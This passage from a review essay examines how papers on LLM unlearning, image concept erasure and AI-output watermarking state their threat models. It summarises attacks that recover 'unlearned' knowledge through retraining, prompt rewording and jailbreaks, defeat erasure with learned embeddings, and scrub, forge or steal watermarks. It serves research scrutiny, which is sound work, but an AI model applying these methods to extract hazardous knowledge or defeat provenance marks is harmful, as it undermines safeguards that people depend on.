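In one experiment, Thaker and colleagues used the TOFU benchmark, in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. They put two ordinary questions into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about an author the model should remember. With two of the three methods they tested, the model often refused to answer either question. In one example using a method called ECO, the model answered both and gave the name it was supposed to withhold.

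In another experiment, Thaker and colleagues took harmless multiple-choice questions and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material the model was meant to forget. The original model generally did better after this change. For a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that accompanies WMDP, they reported a 28 percent drop in performance, almost to the level of guessing.

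Only the leaked name helps an attacker, since a failed question about cell biology reveals nothing dangerous. But the failure suggests that RMU teaches the model to malfunction when certain terms appear. A model that had simply lost its knowledge of viruses should still be able to answer the cell biology question, even though a wrong answer mentions a virus.

Thaker and colleagues also showed how little a good score can mean. They built a filter that blocks any exchange containing the name of a forgotten author. It scored at least 99.7 percent on every TOFU measure they report, although it leaves the model's knowledge untouched. ECO's high score on WMDP had a similar explanation. ECO relies on a classifier to recognize dangerous questions, and the classifier had learned to look for the word "college" in a heading that the testing software adds to many harmless ones. Without the heading, it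 was right only 37 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. (Thaker and colleagues examined the first version of the ECO paper.)

They recommend that authors state what kinds of questions the attacker may ask, whether the attacker can download or retrain the model, and what the model's interface returns. Authors should also state whether the attacker still has the model from before the unlearning, a condition that rarely matters for other defenses. Anyone who downloaded an open model can keep using that copy, whatever its developer removes from the next version. They also suggest reserving "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data, and using "censorship" or "alignment" for blocking a whole topic.

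### How a warning about WMDP got lost

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It consists of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers. Li and colleagues released it with an unlearning method called CUT, which they later replaced with RMU. CUT trains the model to minimize

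$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_f) - \big(h_{\text{old}}(x_f) + c\,u\big)\big\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_r) - h_{\text{old}}(x_r)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $x_f$ is hazardous text, $x_r$ is ordinary text, and $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the internal states of the original and retrained models at one layer. To get the direction $u$, Li and colleagues tell the model that it is a novice in a subject, then that it is an expert, and subtract the second internal state from the first. The first term of the formula pushes the model toward a novice's state when it reads hazardous text, and the second term keeps its states on ordinary text where they were. The constant $c$ sets the size of the push, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The training changes only three layers, so anything stored in the other layers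 remains.

On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent, although the model lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

Li and colleagues apparently say more about the attacker than most unlearning researchers do. Their attacker reaches the model through a company's programming interface (API) and sees only its text and numerical scores. They don't say how many queries the attacker may send or whether the attacker knows about CUT, so the paper falls just short of "specified" on the four-grade scale. Some of their tests used more access than this threat model allows. They searched the model's internal states for the missing knowledge and found little. They also ran an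 automated attack that uses gradients, which an API attacker could not compute. The attack extracted the answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500.

However, Li and colleagues ran this attack on only two questions. An attack that works on half of all questions would fail on two random ones a quarter of the time. They describe the experiment as qualitative, but in their introduction they write without this caveat that "unlearned knowledge cannot be recovered by linear probing or adversarial attacks".

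The paper also warns, in a passage Thaker and colleagues quote, that testing on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Thaker and colleagues list four papers that evaluate unlearning only on WMDP, and say that many more use it with just one or two other benchmarks. One of the four, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, is an attack study. Showing that a defense fails can hardly create a false sense of safety, so the warning matters for at most three of the four.

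The warning is easy to miss because the benchmark paper also states that models with a low WMDP score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use", and researchers looking for a quick test could reasonably cite that sentence instead. The evidence for that claim comes from 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using WMDP to predict how a model will answer other hazardous questions in the same format, but not how it will respond when somebody asks in a different way.

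### What remained after unlearning

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich retrained Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books. To measure success, they had another language model rate how well the retrained model continued passages related to the books. This score, called Familiarity, fell by 77 percent. Lynch, Guo and colleagues then tested the same model in eight other ways in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024).

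The unlearned model remained less familiar with the books than the original when Lynch and colleagues asked in Spanish or Russian, and jailbreak prompts raised its familiarity only modestly. But it did about as well as the original on trivia questions about the books, and slightly better when it had to write short answers. For easy questions, Lynch and colleagues could read the right answer from its internal states as accurately as from the original's. The model had also become less familiar with related subjects, including English mythology.

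The trivia result is the most damaging because it requires no attack. Eldan and Russinovich had disclosed that their tests might be "blind to more adversarial means of extracting information". That limitation covers jailbreaks, but a trivia question is an ordinary prompt. The model did not meet even the weakest definition of "removed", and the Familiarity score failed to show this because training had taught the model to avoid the books' distinctive terms.

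Lynch and colleagues also recorded how 17 earlier works had tested unlearning. None had tried jailbreaks or other languages, and only one had tried retraining the model to restore the knowledge. The 17 are not a random sample, and at least one doesn't propose an unlearning method. Still, the count suggests that in early 2024 almost nobody was testing unlearning against an attacker who tries to recover the removed knowledge.

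Retraining tests are harder to interpret because a model may be relearning the material instead of recovering it. Lynch and colleagues retrained the unlearned model on 8,000 sentences from the Harry Potter books, about a tenth of the text. Its Familiarity score rose almost to the level of the original Llama 2, but it could have learned some of the missing terms from those sentences. Hu and colleagues also published an attack in 2024 that makes an unlearned model relearn what it had lost.

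*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested RMU and an older method called LLMU, and found that retraining on benign text restored the harmful capabilities. The models couldn't have learned hazardous knowledge from text that contained none, so it must still have been in their weights.

The same study reports that simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750 percent. An increase that large multiplies a score by 18.5, and accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so the starting score must have been below 5.5 percent. Guessing on a four-choice test would give 25 percent. A model that scores far below this may not be giving usable answers, and a different prompt might fix that without recovering any knowledge. Still, rewording a prompt requires no more access than the API attacker in the WMDP paper has.

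Shankar and colleagues report recent findings that white-box attackers, who have access to a model's internals, can recover knowledge from models treated with leading unlearning methods. Such attackers are outside the API threat model, so these findings don't show that a model behind a company's interface would leak that knowledge. They do count against unlearning's central promise that the knowledge is no longer there to extract.

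### Unlearning research since 2024

More recent studies test unlearned models in more ways. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) tests them against jailbreaks, retraining and quantization, which compresses a model by storing its parameters less precisely. Quantization can happen without an attacker, since people routinely compress models to run them on cheaper hardware.

Its results show why an unlearning paper needs a threat model. Methods that train the model's output away from the unwanted text generally held up better against retraining on the forgotten subject, while methods that disrupt the model's internal states, as CUT does, held up better against retraining on unrelated subjects. A developer choosing between them needs to know which kind of retraining to expect, and a single "robustness" score would hide this difference.

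*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds a measure called Max-JB to the usual WMDP and MMLU scores. Max-JB is the highest accuracy that any one of several jailbreaks achieves against an unlearned model. Scoring each jailbreak separately keeps repeated guesses from inflating the score. Researchers testing image classifiers can count a failure whenever any attack succeeds, but a model that guesses on a four-choice question has a $1 - 0.75^5$, or 76 percent, chance of being right at least once in five independent tries.

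New methods don't necessarily use the tougher tests. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) proposes an unlearning method, measures the removal of hazardous knowledge by accuracy on WMDP, and uses MMLU to check general knowledge. One of its two models is Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues used in 2024.

Shankar and colleagues reviewed work up to mid-2026, mostly on methods that retrain a model with gradients, and concluded that none of the families of methods they covered achieves true forgetting. They also write that most published evaluations assume a black-box attacker, but they give no count, and neither do Thaker and colleagues for their statement about missing threat models. Both statements can be true, because a reviewer can infer the attacker from a paper's tests even if the paper never describes one. If both are right, unlearning papers typically test at most the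 second meaning of "removed", while their readers may assume the third.

Shankar and colleagues consider that assumption risky for open models, since anyone can look up their architecture and retrain them. For a model available only through a company's website, a black-box test may be appropriate, as long as the paper states that it covers this case.

### Seven erasure methods, 2023

The first large re-test of concept erasure came before that of unlearning. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested seven methods for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and circumvented all of them. To their knowledge, these were all the methods published for it by September 19, 2023.

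The paper states its own assumptions clearly. The attacker has the erased model's weights but can't change them, knows the erasure method, can find example pictures of the concept, and has a moderately large amount of computing power. An image generator turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, and the attack searches for a new list, in effect a made-up word, that makes the model draw the erased concept.

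In one test, Pham and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, such as churches and parachutes, and used a classifier to check whether the objects appeared in the generated images. Before erasure, the classifier recognized the requested object in 77.9 percent of images.

| Method | Changes the weights? | Object recognized after erasure | Object recognized under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) | Yes | 0.2% | 60.1% |
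| Unified Concept Editing | Yes | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | Yes | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Yes | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | Yes | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | No | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Negative Prompt | No | 28.6% | 76.2% |

Results differed widely between objects, which the averages don't show. With Forget-Me-Not, the attack never recovered churches or English springer spaniels, but it recovered parachutes in 93.4 percent of images. "Circumvented" therefore means that each method failed for many concepts, but not necessarily all.

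Pham and colleagues tested whether the attacker's example pictures had taught the model the concept again. They ran the same kind of search for concepts that Stable Diffusion had probably never seen. They also trained a small generator on handwritten digits with one digit left out, then searched for the missing digit. In both cases the search worked significantly worse than for concepts in the training data. Most of the recovered material was therefore probably still in the erased models, although the pictures may have contributed something.

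Pham and colleagues barred the attacker from changing the weights because retraining on enough example pictures would trivially restore a concept. This rule doesn't describe a realistic attacker, since anyone who has the weights can change them. But it makes the result more informative, because the erased model produced the concept without any retraining. A customer of a commercial image service, by contrast, can type words but usually can't enter lists of numbers.

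The attack refutes the original claims only if the erasure papers did not exclude attackers who have the weights. ESD's paper apparently did not exclude them. Pham and colleagues quote its promise "to permanently remove" concepts from the weights and its description of the method as "not easy to circumvent" because it modifies them. A claim about the weights applies to people who have them, so it covers this attack.

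The quotations come only from ESD, so they don't establish what the other six papers promised. Pham and colleagues give a reason to think that weight-changing methods were generally meant to stop the same attacker. Earlier methods, such as Safe Latent Diffusion, leave the weights alone and steer the generator while it runs, and someone with enough access to the model can evade them. Researchers proposed changing the weights partly to solve that problem. The claims for the two methods that only steer the generator may never have covered an attacker with the weights. If so, a break by that attacker would count as "outside".

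### Three recent erasure papers

Researchers who propose erasure methods now commonly test them with published attacks, including Pham and colleagues' attack, which later papers call CCE. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much this has improved disclosure. All three test erasure of nudity and other concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version used in the 2023 re-test.

| Paper | What it states about the attacker | Highest attack success rate reported for nudity | Weakness it admits | Grade |
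|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* | Names of the attacks | 60% | CCE still succeeds often | Named |
| Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* | Names of the attacks, and a mention of full access to the edited model | 83% | No training for robustness, so attacks may succeed | Named |
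| Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase* | Names of the attacks | 0.1% or 30.5%, depending on the detector | None in a limitations section | Named |

None of the three papers sets out all four parts of a threat model, so none is graded "specified". The attacks search for new inputs against each model, which makes them much better than a static test set. But they are existing attacks, and none of the papers reports one designed specifically against its own method. The three papers receive identical grades but differ greatly in candor.

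Chatthee and colleagues are the most direct, stating that their method "does not explicitly optimize for adversarial robustness". They aim instead to erase one concept without damaging similar ones, such as removing Barack Obama but keeping Will Smith. When they tested the method against attacks, UnlearnDiff, which optimizes prompts, succeeded 83 percent of the time and CCE 20 percent. In their limitations section, they write that the model "may still remain vulnerable", a milder warning than these results justify. They say they compared only methods that edit the weights because they wanted erasure to remain effective even if someone had full access to the model, but that aim is hard to reconcile with UnlearnDiff's success rate.

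A reader can still make an informed choice from this paper. STEREO, a competing method built for robustness, held UnlearnDiff to 8 percent in the same test. But it changed the generator's other images far more, scoring 139.47 on a measure of unwanted change, compared with 1.43 for the new method. Someone might prefer the new method for preventing accidental nudity, but not for stopping determined attackers.

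Yin and colleagues claim state-of-the-art robustness in their abstract. The claim rests on four tests, one with ordinary prompts and three with attacks, in which their method, S-GRACE, had an average success rate of 8.8 percent for nudity. STEREO's average was 18.0 percent. In an appendix, they report that CCE succeeds 59.86 percent of the time against S-GRACE but only 5.63 percent against STEREO. Adding this result to the other four changes the order:

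$$\text{S-GRACE: } \frac{2.11+14.79+5.63+12.68+59.86}{5} = 19.0 \qquad \text{STEREO: } \frac{3.52+29.58+7.75+30.99+5.63}{5} = 15.5$$

The ranking also changes if one counts only the most successful attack on each method, which matters more for security. That attack succeeds about 60 percent of the time against S-GRACE and 31 percent against STEREO. Yin and colleagues also disclose this weakness in their conclusion, and their appendix explains that CCE uses far more computation to search for the concept than their method uses in training, while STEREO trains against CCE, which takes more computation. This limitation is unusually informative because it gives the attack, the success rate and a probable reason. It also contradicts the abstract, at least for nudity, and does not appear in the main results table.

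Xiang and colleagues report the strongest results. Their method, VisualErase, retrains the generator on pairs of images, one showing the concept and one edited to remove it. Across seven attacks, the highest success rate was zero for Van Gogh's style, 8 percent for Taylor Swift's face and 0.1 percent for nudity. Several of the same researchers developed one of the attacks, TINA+, which uses no text and succeeded against STEREO 94 percent of the time on Swift's face.

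The nudity figure depends on which evaluator judges whether an attack has succeeded. The usual detector, NudeNet, flagged 36 of 118 cases under one attack, or 30.5 percent. Xiang and colleagues argue that these were false alarms set off by blurred patches, armor and puppets, and they built a stricter evaluator that flagged none. They chose its thresholds using 83 labeled images, on which it raised no false alarms but missed four of the 19 that showed nudity. It might do worse on new images, since the thresholds were fitted to these. The true rate probably lies between the two figures, and the authors deserve credit for publishing both, although the higher one appears only in an appendix.

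The three papers also tested some of the same defenses with the same attack, UnlearnDiff, which two of them abbreviate as UD or UDA. Their success rates for nudity are far apart:

| Defense under attack | Chatthee and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues, NudeNet | Xiang and colleagues, own evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 8% | 31% | 25% | 0% |
| ESD | 92% | 80% | 76% | 6% |

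The last two columns differ only in how the evaluators judged the results. The rest of the variation must come from choices such as the prompts, the detector's threshold and the attack's settings. A paper that says only that a defense "withstands UnlearnDiff" could therefore mean a success rate of zero or 31 percent for the same defense.

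## Watermarks for AI-generated text and images

A watermark adds a hidden signal to a model's output without restricting what the model can produce. An attacker wants the detector, the software that looks for this signal, to give the wrong answer. This may be a student handing in a generated essay or someone who wants people to dismiss a real photograph as AI-made. Researchers use "robust" both for watermarks that withstand these attackers and for watermarks that survive a phone compressing a picture. "Removed" is similarly ambiguous in unlearning research.

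### How a watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and then draws one, favoring those with high scores. In KGW, a widely studied scheme, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software raises the score of every green token. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, write the new score of token $v$ at step $t$ as

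$$l_t^{W}[v] = l_t[v] + b_t(v)$$

where $l_t[v]$ is the original score and $b_t(v)$ is a bonus that depends on the key. If green and red tokens would otherwise be equally likely, a bonus of 0.85 raises the green share from 50 to about 70 percent, because $e^{0.85}/(1+e^{0.85}) \approx 0.70$.

The detector has the key, so it can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. For a text of $T$ tokens, of which $G$ are green, and lists of equal size, a standard test statistic is

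$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

The z-score measures how many standard deviations the number of green tokens lies above the average for unmarked text. Suppose a marked text has 200 tokens, of which 140 are green. Unmarked text of this length would average 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so $z$ is 5.7. A detector that flags texts with 117 or more green tokens would wrongly flag about 1 percent of unmarked texts of this length.

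Suppose someone rewrites 60 percent of the 200-token text. Half of the 120 new tokens are expected to be green, which gives 60, and the 80 old ones contribute 56. The total is 116, one short of what the detector needs to flag the text. If the attacker instead puts 20 marked tokens into 180 unmarked ones, the expected count is only 104.

Image watermarks usually rely on two neural networks trained together. One adds a faint pattern to a finished picture, and the other looks for it. Other schemes act earlier, on the long list of random numbers from which an image generator starts. They use a secret key to choose some features of these numbers, such as which ones are positive. The detector later works backward from the picture to estimate the starting numbers.

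### Removing, forging and learning the secret

Li and colleagues distinguish three attacker goals. Scrubbing removes the mark from a text while keeping it usable. Spoofing produces text that the detector accepts as marked but that the watermarked model didn't write. Stealing recovers part of the secret, such as which tokens are on the green list, and can make both scrubbing and spoofing easier.

A watermark that nobody can remove may still be easy to forge, so evidence that it resists one attack is weak evidence that it resists the other. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) therefore defines robustness and unforgeability separately. Robustness requires the detector to recognize marked content after any transformation from a permitted set. Unforgeability requires that an attacker who can have content marked on request cannot produce anything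 else the detector accepts, apart from a defined set of variations on the content already marked.

Few readers will keep these goals apart if a paper's abstract says only that a watermark is "secure".

### Robustness reported as security

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the system that Google uses to mark its AI-generated pictures. They separate everyday use, such as cropping and compression, from malicious use, and they use "robustness" for the first and "security" for the second. The difference is between an average and a worst case. Let $x_w$ be a marked image, $\tau$ a change to it, and $g$ a detector that returns 1 if it finds the mark and 0 if it doesn't:

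$$\text{robustness: } \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[g(\tau(x_w))\big] \qquad\qquad \text{security against removal: } \; \min_{\tau \in \mathcal{A}} \, g(\tau(x_w))$$

The average covers ordinary edits, while the minimum covers $\mathcal{A}$, everything the attacker could do. If a mark survives 999 of 1,000 possible edits, its average survival rate is 99.9 percent, but an attacker who finds the remaining edit can remove the mark every time.

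The most common gap in watermark papers is that they measure average performance and leave readers to infer the worst case. In their survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) write that many methods withstand basic distortions but fail against more sophisticated attacks.

Terms such as "worst case" can also be confusing. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of their system for outside partners, on 30 ordinary transformations. They set the detector to flag 0.1 percent of unmarked images. It found the mark in 99.98 percent of marked images when the strength of each transformation varied at random, and in 99.72 percent in the "worst" setting, which applied each transformation at its most severe, such as the largest rotation in the tested range. "Worst" doesn't mean that anyone searched for a change that would defeat the detector.

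Researchers also disagree about the words themselves:

| | Ordinary processing | Deliberate removal | Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | Robustness | Security | Security |
| Cao and colleagues | Robustness | Robustness | Security |
| Gesny and Giboulot | Robustness | Security if the attacker learns the key, adversarial robustness if the attacker fools the decoder | The same division as for removal |

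The last row comes from *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026). A scheme described as "robust but not secure" could therefore resist deliberate removal in one paper and be untested against it in another.

### The dispute over SynthID-Image

In a September 2026 paper, Gesny and Giboulot argue that the field neglects security. They examine neural watermarks added to finished images, including Meta's Seal family and Adobe's TrustMark. To their knowledge, SynthID-Image is the only work of this type that specifically discusses watermark security. They say it confuses watermark security with adversarial robustness and model theft, and seems to treat adversarial machine learning as the main way to attack a watermark.

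The SynthID-Image paper supports only part of this charge. It groups all these problems under security, and the attack tools it lists come largely from adversarial machine learning. But it lists removal, forgery, model extraction and secret extraction as separate objectives, and states that adversarial robustness is "an important but not the only part of security". It also discusses attacks that compare several marked versions of an image or move a mark from one image to another. Gowal and colleagues use "security" as a broad term, but they don't confuse the problems it covers.

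Gesny and Giboulot still have a good reason to want a narrower term, because a single "security" score would hide the difference between two kinds of attack. Someone who learns the key can put any message on any image, while fooling the decoder yields one altered image, and the same trick may not work on the next.

The more serious gap in the SynthID-Image paper is that it reports no success rates for deliberate attacks. The paper describes attackers with different goals, access, knowledge and resources, and says the team found relevant attacks through red-teaming (attacking its own system) and added them to its automated benchmarks. The results section covers only image quality and the 30 ordinary transformations. The stated aim is to make black-box attacks "computationally infeasible at scale", but the paper gives no number of queries or computing budget, so outsiders can't check whether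 the system meets that aim. On the four-grade scale, the paper falls just short of "specified" despite its long discussion of attackers.

Gesny and Giboulot state their own threat model more precisely. Their attacker wants to forge a particular user's mark. The attacker has a collection of marked images and knows everything about the system except the secret key. Most of the neural schemes they criticize have no secret key, so this attacker already knows everything needed to forge a mark. Even if the operator hides the decoder's final step, the attacker can work it out from a limited number of marked images.

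Their alternative, SNW, adds a key. A table gives it a security score of infinity, compared with about 1 for three existing schemes. The score measures resistance to principal component analysis, one statistical method of estimating the key from marked images, and the proof relies on a simplified model of the decoder's output. The paper explicitly excludes adversarial robustness from its security analysis. A reader who saw only the table could easily think "infinity" meant security against every kind of forgery.

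### The impossibility result

Papers on watermarks often leave out a few conditions that determine whether someone can defeat the watermark: whether the attacker can consult the detector and how often, what the attacker knows about the scheme, whether the attacker has another capable model, and how much the attack can damage the output before it counts as a failure. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) specifies most of these conditions and proves that, under them, no watermark can resist removal.

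They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without seriously reducing quality. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes. The proof concerns strong watermarks and makes two assumptions about the attacker:

- The attacker can judge whether an output is as good a response to the prompt as the original was. The paper calls this a quality oracle.
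- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead to a wide range of other good responses. The paper calls this a perturbation oracle.

The attack starts from the marked output and repeatedly makes small changes, keeping each one only if the quality holds up. The attacker doesn't need the key or the detector, or even to know which scheme was used. A usable detector rarely flags unmarked content, so marked outputs can be only a small part of all good responses. If the detector's false-positive rate is 1 percent, a long enough random walk among good responses should end at a response with only about a 1 percent chance of being flagged.

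Before the theorem, researchers could simply disagree about whether removing a watermark would ruin the text. Now anyone who accepts the proof but still thinks removal would ruin the text has to dispute one of its assumptions, which people can test. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) revisits the result, restating the theorem and listing its assumptions individually.

Zhang and colleagues argue that both assumptions are realistic. Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, so the watermarked model can serve as its own judge, and a much weaker open model can make the changes. The attacker's second model therefore doesn't have to match the first. (An attacker who already had an unmarked model of equal quality could simply use that one.)

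They tested the attack on three text watermarks applied to Llama 2 7B:

| Scheme | Average $z$ before | Average $z$ after | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

The last column ranges from −1 (GPT-4 always strongly preferred the original text) to +1 (it always strongly preferred the altered one). All three averages end below 1.645, the threshold for a detector with a 5 percent false-positive rate. KGW's is only just below it, so such a detector could still catch many individual texts. The quality scores cover only texts on which the attack succeeded.

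This result depends heavily on the definition of quality. The altered essay has to earn the same grade, but it doesn't have to say the same thing. That suits a student with an open-ended assignment better than a propagandist whose text has to keep a particular false claim, although the propagandist could make keeping the claim part of the quality test. If a prompt has only one good answer, the random walk has no other good answer to reach, but there is also no room to embed a watermark.

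The theorem does not apply to weak watermarks, which Zhang and colleagues say can still keep AI-generated content out of training data and make cheating less convenient. Authors can claim these benefits without contradicting the theorem, provided they list the changes the watermark is meant to survive.

### Security games and access to the detector

Cryptographers often state a security claim as a game. The rules specify what an attacker receives, what it may ask and what counts as winning. The claim is that no efficient attacker wins noticeably more often than a stated baseline. In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) use such games to replace what they describe as implicit security assumptions in some earlier work on image watermarks.

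| Game | Attacker's goal | Samples the attacker sees | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| IND0 | Tell marked from unmarked | One | None |
| IND1 | Tell marked from unmarked | Many | None |
| REM1 | Remove the mark | Many | None |
| REM2 | Remove the mark | Many | A batch of queries, all chosen in advance |

An earlier scheme was proven secure under the rules of REM1. It hid the detector's decision rule behind a secret mathematical transformation that was the same for every image. Lee and Chang showed that an attacker with REM2's access could closely approximate the transformation by sending the detector many altered samples and analyzing which ones lost the mark. The earlier proof remains correct, but it doesn't apply once people can query the detector. Lee and Chang note that Google already gives the public access to a SynthID detector and that Anthropic has announced a detection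 service for its text watermarks.

The attack also requires many queries. At the size used by the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, it made $16{,}384^2$ queries, or about 268 million, which took about 23 hours on five graphics processors in the laboratory. If a public service allowed 1,000 queries a day per account, someone with 1,000 accounts would need about nine months to make that many.

Lee and Chang's own scheme adds a second transformation that changes with every image. They prove that, for any attacker who follows the rules of REM2 and may change the generator's starting numbers by at most $\sigma$,

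$$\Pr[\text{attacker removes the mark}] - \Pr[\text{random noise of size } \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \text{ removes it}] \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ arises because the mark is spread over two equal halves of a space. An attacker can find the halves and put the whole change into one of them. Random noise splits its energy evenly between the two, so it needs twice the total energy, or $\sqrt{2}$ times the size, to match the attack in that half.

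In a test on 100 images, with the largest permitted change, a targeted removal attack and random noise each succeeded 8 percent of the time against a one-bit watermark. With a 512-bit message, the attack succeeded 19 percent of the time and the noise 17 percent.

The theorem establishes security against removal, while *Watermarks in the Sand* proves that removal is impossible to prevent. These results can both be right because the papers define failure differently. Lee and Chang's attacker must stay close to the original starting numbers, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow any output of equal quality, however different. Lee and Chang's scheme is therefore a weak watermark under the earlier paper's definition, though its proof is unusually strong.

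Lee and Chang also state the limits of their guarantee. It doesn't cover an attacker who chooses each query after seeing the last answer, and they outline how such an attacker could probably recover the fixed transformation. They say limiting queries would slow this attacker but would not provide a cryptographic guarantee. The proof also doesn't cover attacks on the step that works backward from the picture to the starting numbers, and they tested those attacks only by experiment. The games don't cover forgery.

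### Three benchmarks

Benchmarks can compare many watermarking schemes against the same attacks. WaterPark, the text benchmark in *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also holds the attacker's abilities and goal constant. The attacker has samples of marked and unmarked text but can't reproduce the marking procedure or query the detector, and must remove the mark while preserving the meaning. The figures below show how often the detector still recognized marked text from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

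| Change to the text | KGW | Unigram | EXP | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Synonyms | 89% | 98% | 99% | 92% |
| Typos | 22% | 93% | 98% | 32% |
| One marked passage making up 10% of the text | 0% | 86% | 87% | 4% |
| Heavier of two paraphrase settings | 49% | 88% | 74% | 50% |
| Translation into French and back | 22% | 92% | 98% | 23% |

KGW does badly with typos because each green list depends on the text before it, so a change to one token can also spoil the evidence from the next. Unigram uses the same list throughout. (The paper's text describes EXP as more vulnerable to translation than to paraphrasing, but its published figures show the opposite.)

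The random walk used by Zhang and colleagues cut Unigram's average $z$ from 8.2 to 1.5, even though Unigram looks secure in this table. The two experiments used different models and texts, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the main difference is probably the attack. Translation changes a text once, without checking whether the mark is likely to be gone, while the random walk keeps making changes and doesn't have to preserve the original meaning. A paper could therefore mislead readers about Unigram's security by accurately reporting that it survives translation.

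MarkSec, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, assumes an attacker who knows neither the model's parameters nor the key, and records what else each attack needs. One attack on KGW-style schemes needs only collected texts. Another, DE-MARK, needs live access to the watermarked model, the prompts, and the model's scores for possible tokens. Comparing their success rates without mentioning this difference would be misleading.

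Li and colleagues also count an attack as successful only if the resulting text passes an automatic quality check, which changes how the attacks rank. On news and web text, an attack called SIRA removed the watermark most often, but asking a language model to rewrite the text succeeded more often once quality counted. Attacks that first stole information about the watermark often did worse than ordinary rewriting. When DE-MARK forged watermarked text, the detector accepted 98 to 100 percent of it, but only 47 to 64 percent of the forged text was accepted and also passed the quality check.

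In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) ran 34 attacks on 32 image watermarks, using 1,000 pictures from each of two datasets. No watermark withstood every attack. Many modern ones survived moderate compression, blur and small crops but failed when the picture was rotated by anything other than a right angle. Regeneration, in which another image model redraws the picture, was the most damaging attack, especially to marks added to finished images. Some marks placed during generation held up much better.

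Abud and colleagues also tried marking each picture a second time with the same scheme. This effectively erased the first mark with most schemes, but if a scheme used a secret key, the first mark could survive when the second used a different key. The test assumes an attacker who can run the marking software. The paper says it uses a unified threat model, but it mainly groups attacks by technique and doesn't state what the attacker knows in each case.

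WARP's detection rates also depend on an assumption about the detector. Abud and colleagues set the false-positive rate at 0.01 percent by calculation, treating the bits read from an unmarked image as independent coin flips. Gowal and colleagues warn that such calculations can mislead, and instead measured false positives on a large set of images. If the bits aren't independent, the true false-positive rate could be well above 0.01 percent, and WARP's detection rates would be overstated.

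### Are authors specifying more?

The evidence doesn't show whether a growing share of watermark papers state their assumptions. Both Gesny and Giboulot and Cao and colleagues offer expert judgments that aren't based on a count of papers, as was also the case for unlearning. The recent papers with formal definitions stand out partly because they criticize other papers for lacking them, so they can't be treated as representative of the field.

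Precise definitions of watermark security date back to at least 2001. Gesny and Giboulot quote one from that year, by Kalker, under which unauthorized users must be unable to remove, detect, estimate, write or modify the hidden bits. They describe more exact measures developed from then until 2013, and note that researchers were studying attacks through the detector in the 1990s. Neural watermarks became popular after 2018, and by their account the papers introducing them mostly stopped discussing security. Recent work on security may therefore be a return to earlier practice.

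A count of papers could also miss security work that researchers publish separately. Several of PixelSeal's developers published a study on forging watermarks two months before the paper introducing PixelSeal, one of the schemes that Gesny and Giboulot criticize. Someone who read only the PixelSeal paper would not learn how easily an attacker might forge the scheme's watermark.

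## Mandatory limitations sections and conference checklists

Some conferences have tried to get more of this information into papers by requiring a limitations section or making authors answer a checklist when they submit. These rules could have three separate effects, which the table illustrates with invented limitations sections for a jailbreak filter. In this example, other researchers later break the filter by rewording blocked prompts until one gets through.

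| Possible effect of a rule | Example of what authors might write | What researchers have measured |
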